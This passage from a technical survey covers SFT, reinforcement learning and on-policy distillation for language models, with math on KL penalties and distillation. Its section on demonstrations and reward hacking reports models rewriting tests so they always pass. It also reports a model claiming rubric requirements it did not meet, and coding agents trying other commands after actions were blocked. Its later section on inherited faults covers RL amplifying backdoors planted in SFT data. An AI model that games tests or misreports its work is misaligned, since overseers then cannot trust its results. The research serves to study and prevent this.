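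A second experiment used a 760-million-weight model and mixed general material, such as web text, code and reasoning, into reinforcement learning on mathematics. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed when this material made up as much as 5% of the tokens, and the model retained more of its general knowledge. None of the KL penalties that Song and colleagues tried gave both benefits. The mixed models were less accurate at coding than the staged one at first, but overtook it when the models were later trained on coding. Both experiments used models far smaller than those in the other comparisons, and most of the material in the second was ordinary text rather than demonstrations.

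Mixing may also preserve variety in the model's answers. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a method that computes an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update separately from the same weights, then averages the results. Among methods with one demonstration per problem, this one had the highest chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts. It beat SFT alone, RL alone and SFT-then-RL. This measure matters most to developers who plan to sample many answers and check them.

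### What the first stage contributes

In mathematics, SFT gave the weaker Llama models knowledge that they lacked. On other tasks, it may teach a way of working that helps only after reinforcement learning. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent to handle long documents by writing notes and clearing older text from its working memory. Models with and without SFT had nearly the same accuracy when reinforcement learning began. Without SFT, the agent almost completely stopped condensing its text within 20 steps and never resumed. With SFT, it learned to condense less often but more effectively. SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat SFT alone by 23.9 points and reinforcement learning alone by 8.8.

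The demonstrations may not need to be correct if the model can already learn the task from reward. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) put deliberate errors into worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Accuracy after SFT fell as the share of corrupted solutions rose, but reinforcement learning restored it almost to the level reached with clean data, even when every solution contained errors. Such a recovery is unlikely on problems where the model never samples a correct answer.

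Demonstrations can also teach things that the reward leaves out. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), models learned to answer chemistry questions with software tools. The reward was based only on their choice of tools, while the demonstrations ended with a complete answer. Across three base models, SFT alone beat RL alone by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points on the share of questions answered successfully.

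Combining SFT with reinforcement learning doesn't always work. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* studies models that reason about images as well as text. SFT improved their answers to difficult questions but made them wordier and less accurate on simple ones, while reinforcement learning encouraged short answers and improved generalization more. The researchers tried the two methods in sequence, in alternation and with a gradual transition, but according to Niu and colleagues, none combined the strengths of both.

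## Do demonstrations prevent reward hacking?

Demonstrations don't reliably prevent reward hacking, and carelessly prepared ones can cause it. They could help by making the model less likely to hack when reinforcement learning begins, by constraining the policy during training, or by defining a reward that gives hacking a lower score. Few experiments vary the demonstrations and count hacks directly. Higher benchmark scores aren't enough to show that demonstrations reduce hacking, because a model can improve on a benchmark and still cheat whenever it has the chance.

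### Do they give a safer starting point?

The clearest test so far suggests that the contents of the demonstrations matter a great deal. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Countdown number puzzle as two code files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could edit a file so that the test passed anyway. Training rewarded only passing the test, apart from a small reward for format. The researchers also checked every answer against the original puzzle, so they could count hacks exactly.

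Researchers first ran reinforcement learning on eight instruction-tuned models without further demonstrations, and only two learned to hack. They then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after fine-tuning. But within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, some of them had started, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking on over 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, so the effect depends on the model.

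The demonstrations also influenced the type of hack. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without o4-mini's solutions, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

The hacks were in the data because the researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. A flawed reward can therefore corrupt the demonstrations as well as the reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before SFT, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. This doesn't show that clean demonstrations protected the model, because it hadn't hacked without demonstrations either. The evidence would be stronger if clean demonstrations stopped hacking in the two models that hacked without them.

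OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2026. As Rogero recounts, a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to fine-tune new models, which spread the behavior further.

Demonstrations without hacks can also teach a model to please the grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a teacher wrote answers to science questions to satisfy a rubric, and a model learned from them through SFT. During later reinforcement learning, the model increasingly claimed to have met the rubric's requirements without supplying the content. By update 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the judge stopped giving credit for these claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The search flagged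 only 1.7% of answers from a model that started from on-policy distillation, and that model's score barely changed under the stricter judge. Both models learned from a teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained with reinforcement learning alone would have done.

Some evidence favors demonstrations. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports reward hacking in runs that started from the base model or an early SFT checkpoint, where the reward rose while the success rate stagnated. The base model followed the task poorly, and SFT at least taught it the format and how to produce reasonable answers. This supports the idea that a model is less likely to hack the reward if it can do the task, but the paper only gives examples of hacking and doesn't compare rates.

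A model that rarely hacks at first may still hack more later in training. *SimHack* (2026) found that the initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking takes over. Runs from the same starting policy differed markedly when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training gpt-oss-20b to have a particular character, with rules or values to follow, did not prevent it from learning to hack coding tasks. This is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, because character training differs from SFT on worked solutions.

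### How a KL penalty restrains a hack

How well a KL penalty restrains a hack depends on the penalty's strength and on how rare the hack is in the reference model. For a single prompt, the best policy maximizes:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. The usual derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full, adds a term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to enforce this. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives:

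$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Hence:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Any other policy scores lower on the penalized objective, by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the corresponding identity for multi-step tasks.

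Suppose a coding problem has three possible answers. An honest solution passes most of the tests and earns 0.7, a failed attempt earns 0, and a hack that rewrites the tests earns 1. The reference model produces the hack only once in a thousand attempts. The optimal policies are:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Honest solution | Failed attempt | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
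| 1 | 46.3% | 53.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 42.6% | under 0.1% | 57.4% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A weaker penalty first helps the honest solution replace failures, and then lets the hack replace the honest solution. The rise and fall resembles the overoptimization law. The hack overtakes the honest solution when:

$$\beta < \frac{r_{\text{hack}} - r_{\text{honest}}}{\log\left(\pi_0(\text{honest})/\pi_0(\text{hack})\right)} = \frac{0.3}{\log 300} \approx 0.053$$

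Demonstrations can make the hack rarer in the reference model, but this formula depends on that rarity only logarithmically. If demonstrations made the hack 100 times rarer, the threshold would fall only to about 0.029. With R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, the honest solution would have to start out about $10^{130}$ times as likely as the hack to remain more likely. These figures describe the optimum, and a real run may stop long before reaching it or never sample the hack.

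A strong penalty has the opposite problem, since at $\beta = 1$ more than half the answers still fail. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found the same trade-off in coding experiments. Without regularization, the model hacked up to 49.8% of the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the paper's own regularizer, PPR, reduced hacking to almost zero and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

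### Why an SFT loss can work as a regularizer

Another way to restrain the policy is to keep training on demonstrations. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove that this can limit overoptimization when a model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons. The set may contain no evidence about some unusual answer, and a reward learned from it could then be far too high for that answer. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the policy that does best against the most pessimistic reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

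$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_b) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)\right\}$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_b$ from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is low when the reward predicts people's choices well, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Lowering the reward of an answer that no comparison covers doesn't increase $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$, so the policy isn't guaranteed a high score for it.

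Under certain conditions on the possible rewards, swapping the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the solution. The best policy for a given reward is then $\pi^*$, and its penalized value is $\beta \log Z$. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y_b) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_b \mid x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The objective contains $-r(x,y_b) + \beta\log Z$, so the two terms in $\log Z$ cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is:

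$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(y_b \mid x)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline answers. The second is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding an ordinary imitation loss is therefore equivalent to being pessimistic about the reward.

DPO alone can leave probability on bad answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers a to b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability, so a policy that gives a and c 50% each is optimal. Adding the SFT loss on a drives the probability of a to 100%.

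With $N$ comparisons, the theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi$ in true reward. With high probability the gap is at most:

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of possible rewards. $C$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the answers that $\pi$ gives. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among those considered and that $C$ is finite, so it guarantees little about good answers that the data barely represent. The bound is also very loose. If $R$ is 5, $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000, and the bound is uninformative until there are tens of millions of comparisons.

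Liu and colleagues tested the method, called RPO, on two chat models with about 7 billion weights each. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 examples in each test, neither result is clearly different from chance. RPO also kept the preferred answers in the preference data more probable than DPO did, but its SFT loss raises that probability directly, so this is weak evidence of less hacking.

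The theorem doesn't cover online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a related form of pessimism in that setting. It penalizes an answer for differing from the SFT model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, and shows that this is equivalent to using the most pessimistic plausible reward. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) adds an SFT loss on the model's own correct rollouts, intended to reduce hacking. This loss could easily increase hacking if the checker accepts hacks, because the model would then imitate them too.

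### When rewards have heavy tails

A KL penalty may fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence.

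Suppose the reference model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise leaves the answers alone:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of extreme answers | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | about 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | about 0.0003 |

The extreme answers become rarer as $t$ grows, but their scores rise enough to compensate. If the probability fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so its true quality is about the same. Good demonstrations wouldn't prevent this, because the theorem holds for any reference model that gives the reward a heavy tail.

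Kwa and colleagues' own evidence suggests that current rewards aren't heavy-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts with two open reward models and found distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by over 13 and the average reward by less than 0.03. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, as RLVR's pass/fail checks already do. But bounding can cause problems. For example, capping a trading model's reward would remove its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

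Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. But the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of quality, which is how Kwa and colleagues explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Bounding the reward doesn't stop ordinary hacking either, since no reward in the three-answer example exceeded 1 and the hack still won under a weak penalty.

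### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*: the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model of the demonstrators, not to the demonstrators themselves. Suppose the demonstrators would never take some harmful action, but the model imitating them gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitator, including that 1%, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the demonstrators. SFT does little to correct this, since assigning 1% of the probability to something people never do raises the loss by only about 0.01.

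The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal imitator that weighs every explanation of its data gives some weight to the possibility that the demonstrators would act normally until some unprecedented event and then pursue reward by any means. That explanation fits all past data as well as the ordinary one does, but it takes longer to describe. If the extra description takes 30 bits, the imitator gives it roughly a billionth of the weight. A policy that behaves this way then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 30 bits (21 in natural-logarithm units, or nats), however long it continues. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

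Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They had Mixtral, a pre-trained language model, play a student and trained a second policy, also based on Mixtral, to play the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total KL divergence over the conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. It learned to say almost nothing, because the student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the KL limit, but continuing it added little divergence. With the limit of 20, the teacher also switched to single line breaks, which made room for more empty replies.

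GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations about 85% of the time with the lower limit and 89% with the higher one. A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior with a one-in-22,000 chance under the original model. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that so many real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence. The experiment was small, and Mixtral imitates general text, not a careful set of demonstrations. The experiment supports the claim that a model can exploit simple behavior without diverging much from the original, but today's models are too weak to test the rest of the argument.

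Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every plausible model of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If any of these models gives an action zero probability, the imitator does too. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a human for help.

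If the plausible models include a correct model of the demonstrators, this imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. It would also need people available to answer its requests, though in theory these become rarer over time.

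### Matching the reward of demonstrations

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations to change the goal itself. Their method trains the model to earn the same score as a demonstration $y_d$, not the highest possible one:

$$R(x,y) = -\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\right)^2$$

If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of −1 and a hack that scores 9 gets −25. The model can still write something quite different from the demonstration, as long as the scores match. However, the model isn't rewarded for doing better than the demonstration, and every training prompt needs a demonstration.

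The first of three experiments in 2024 rewarded the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for writing text to which a frozen copy of the model assigned high probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced repetitive, unnatural text. Training the model to match the score of human-written Wikipedia passages avoided this, and its average score came within 1% of theirs.

In the second experiment, a sentiment classifier rewarded positive movie reviews. Maximizing the classifier's score brought the reviews' naturalness, as rated by a judge model, close to zero. The new method's reviews were about as natural as SFT's and more often positive. A carefully tuned KL penalty also worked well, so the new method's main advantage was that it needed less tuning.

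In the third experiment, on summarization, the model matched the demonstrations' average reward but not their length. Its average reward was 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens and theirs only 40. Adding length as a second reward to match brought the average down to 39 tokens. Ordinary reward maximization caused no obvious overoptimization on this task apart from the extra length, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether matching the demonstrations' rewards prevents severe hacking.

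The method would do nothing against hacks that fool a pass/fail checker. If the demonstration passes, an answer that passes gets 0 and one that fails gets −1. Both are the original reward minus 1, so a successful hack still earns as much as a correct solution.

### Repairing the reward

Repairing the reward is more direct. If the hack in the three-answer example earned 0 instead of 1, it would become rarer at every penalty strength, and the developer could use a weak penalty without worrying about the hack. Khalifa and colleagues tried a partial repair on the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned from contaminated demonstrations, reducing the reward for a hack by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest reduction, a hack still earned more than a failure, but hacking fell below 20% and the model kept getting better at the real puzzle. Warnings in the prompt also suppressed hacking, but they impaired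 puzzle solving much more, and with the stricter warning the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

In this environment every hack involves editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files before and after was enough to apply the penalty. Most hacks are harder to recognize, as Anthropic found when it repaired its environments. Closing one loophole can also lead a model to try another. Rogero describes coding agents that tried other commands after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Filtering hacks out of demonstrations is easier in one respect, because the developer checks a fixed set of answers once, while reinforcement learning produces new answers throughout the run.

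## What do demonstrations cost, and can a teacher grade the model's own answers instead?

Demonstrations can teach a model things it would never find alone, but they have drawbacks. A model trained only on someone else's text may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. It may also lose older skills, explore less during later reinforcement learning and pick up the faults of whoever wrote the text. On-policy distillation instead has a teacher model grade the student's own answers. This avoids some of these problems and can take far less compute than reinforcement learning, but it needs a capable teacher, which developers usually train with reinforcement learning.

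### Errors that compound

Suppose a student has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake at each token, and that it never gets back on track afterward because no demonstration showed it how. The expected number of bad tokens in an answer of $T$ tokens is then:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds while $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an answer of 100 tokens contains about 5 bad tokens on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens contains about 368. If the student recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 bad tokens for the shorter answer and 1 for the longer one.

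Real models fall somewhere in between, because they notice and correct some of their mistakes. Demonstrations that include corrections, as DeepSeek-R1's long solutions do, should also help. But reasoning models write very long answers, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which explains and tests the method, describes compounding error as particularly severe in long answers.

### Does SFT only memorize?

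Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model could still do a task after its rules changed. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B an initial round of SFT, then trained it further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test.

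The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

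The same pattern held for changes in appearance. When a model trained on black cards was tested on red ones, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT lowered it from 23.6% to 13.7%.

The model probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because it kept answering with compass directions, not because it lost the ability to navigate. Random guessing among a handful of possible moves would score higher than 1.3%. Every demonstration had used the same rule, so training did little to make the model use the rule in the prompt. According to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), developers can narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its title, namely that long SFT on uniform demonstrations teaches a model to ignore instructions that never varied.

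The experiment did not favor RL alone either. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT in the text card game, every RL run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the software could not extract a result to reward. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore accuracy under the changed rules.

### Why SFT forgets more

Training on a new task can also make a model lose unrelated skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning or SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement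 learning but fell substantially with SFT as the model learned the new task. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a marked drop in the old scores.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved on the new task, measured by:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model after. In a small image-recognition experiment, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model, and for the language models it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights was a much weaker predictor.

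Reinforcement learning moves the model less because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the model's answers to a question are correct with probability $P$. Let $q^*$ be the policy that keeps only those correct answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. For any other policy $q$ that is always correct:

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \log\frac{1}{P}$$

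The first term on the right is never negative, so $q^*$ is the closest perfect policy to the starting model. In the image experiment, the network saw a handwritten digit, and any answer of the same parity (even or odd) counted as correct. For some even digit, it might initially answer "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd number otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20%, at a distance of 0.69 from the starting model. Demonstrations that always give "8" are just as correct, but they pull the network to a distance of 2.30.

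Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the closest optimal policy under certain conditions. In practice, the ordinary update does not quite do this, because Sinha and colleagues showed that it favors whichever correct answer is already most probable. The proof also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it almost equally well in the image experiment.

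Further tests suggest that the source of the text matters more than the training method. A simple method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. An offline method that also used wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so GRPO's advantage did not come from penalizing mistakes. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning achieved the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself.

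Thinking Machines found something similar when it trained Qwen3-8B on company documents. It mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's chat skills. Replies written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved those skills better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B.

### The learning rate matters too

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) isolated the effect of the training text's source. A student model with about 1 billion weights learned to match the probabilities that a teacher with 8 billion weights gave every possible next token, using text generated by either the student or the teacher. The best average accuracy on three reasoning tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

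Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. In a finer comparison on an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's at nearly every learning rate.

This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, whose comparison also covered many settings. Its demonstrations gave one answer from an outside source, while Piskorz and colleagues used the full probabilities of a teacher from the same model family, which may have kept the teacher's text close to the student's. A higher learning rate may also simply move the model further. But their result means that a developer whose model forgets too much should try a lower learning rate before paying for on-policy training. The only consistent advantage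 of training on the student's own text was better accuracy on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

### Less exploration, and gentler forms of SFT

SFT raises the probability of one particular answer, which could leave reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to explore. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, report that entropy fell rapidly during SFT on mathematics. But the finished SFT model still had an entropy of 0.31, twice that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, which was already very low at 0.15. In another experiment, on Qwen3-8B, SFT cut entropy at words associated with reasoning from 0.97 to 0.24. Whether SFT narrows a model therefore depends heavily on the model it starts with.

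Wang and colleagues propose CurioSFT, which trains the model on demonstrations and also toward a slightly less certain version of itself, made by raising the temperature. A higher temperature evens out the token probabilities, so at 1.5 a 90/10 split between two tokens becomes 81/19. The tokens keep their order, and most of the added randomness goes to alternatives that already had a reasonable probability. The method raises the temperature most where the model is uncertain, and less for facts and numbers. It improved average accuracy by 2.5 points after SFT and by 5.0 points after the reinforcement learning that followed.

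Several other methods soften SFT by changing how much each token counts. DFT multiplies each token's update by the probability the model already gives it, so surprising tokens count for less. ASFT adds a KL penalty to DFT, and ProFiT ignores low-probability tokens. *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts for how hard each problem is for the model, imitating the expert strongly on problems the model fails and relying more on the model's own correct answers on easier ones.

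These methods can look much better than plain SFT, but the size of the gain depends on how good the plain SFT is. Both experiments below trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Miao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 19.4% | 48.5% |
| DFT | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| New method | 32.3% (RASFT) | 51.0% (CurioSFT) |

DFT gained nearly 13 points in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, who used 10,000 demonstrations. Their plain SFT lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 7.3% to 1.9%. DFT gained nothing in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used 46,000 longer solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Gentler SFT seems to help most when the demonstrations or settings would otherwise damage the model.

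### Inherited faults

A student learns whatever is in its teacher's text, including habits that have little to do with solving the problem. Thinking Machines cites earlier evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Readers may then trust the student more than they should.

Demonstrations can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model through its training data. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) added poisoned examples to the SFT data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models showed the behavior in at most 0.2% of answers after SFT. Reinforcement learning with clean data and an unmodified reward then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

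The behavior spread, like any other trait, because answers that had it earned more reward than the model's unaided attempts. In one run, it appeared in no rollouts for the first 144 updates but in nearly all rollouts by update 300. When the researchers used a smaller share of poisoned examples, reinforcement learning did not amplify the behavior.

This makes a check between the two stages unreliable. If a behavior occurs in one answer in a thousand, a developer who reads 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing it. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the model during and after reinforcement learning. Monitoring is also difficult. Only 1 of the 22 answers that their best automated auditor flagged in a spot check was a real case.

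### How a teacher grades an answer

On-policy distillation starts with the student's own text:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given each token at that point.
3. The training software compares the two models' probabilities and updates the student.

The aim is to reduce the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi_S$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ at every point in the text:

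$$\text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The simplest version needs only the probability of the token that the student sampled. It treats the difference in log-probabilities as that token's advantage and then applies the usual policy-gradient update:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a student is working out $3 + 4 \times 2$ and has written "First we". The student gives "add" a probability of 80% and "multiply" 20%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. If the student samples "add", the advantage is $\log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.08$, and the update makes "add" less likely. If it samples "multiply", the advantage is $\log(0.9/0.2) \approx +1.50$. The reverse KL divergence starts at 1.36 and falls to 0.51 when the student gives each word 50%. Once the student matches the teacher, both advantages are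 zero.

A teacher's grading may not penalize a wrong final answer. Thinking Machines shows a student answering a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were ordinary arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began the mistaken approach, but it did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Reinforcement learning with GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the response equally.

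### Many scores per answer

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, and only about 0.47 bits if the student passes a tenth of the time. A teacher scores every token separately, so a 10,000-token answer gets 10,000 scores. The student can learn from these scores even when all eight answers in a group fail, a case in which GRPO with a pass/fail reward provides no learning signal.

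Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, found that most tokens get a score near zero, while a few get very large negative scores that can dominate the update. These large negative scores can suppress plausible reasoning too early and make entropy collapse, so on-policy distillation doesn't guarantee variety. It also samples from a student that changes during training, so the numerical mismatch between sampling and training software can still affect it.

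The savings can nevertheless be large. Thinking Machines reproduces these results from Alibaba's Qwen team for a student with 8 billion weights:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation (SFT) | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines first trained a similar student on 400,000 demonstrations, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million demonstrations to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. Neither comparison includes the computation used to make the teacher, which is small per student only if many students share the teacher.

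Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. The student therefore can't exploit errors in a reward model, but it can still learn bad behavior from the teacher. If the teacher cheats on tests, a student that matches it closely will cheat too.

### Why the student still needs a start

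The student can learn from reverse KL only where it already gives the teacher's choices some probability. Forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$, averages over the teacher's choices instead and has no such weakness. The logit of a token is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. For each token $v$, the two objectives push the logit by:

$$\text{forward: } \pi_T(v) - \pi_S(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} + \text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)\right]$$

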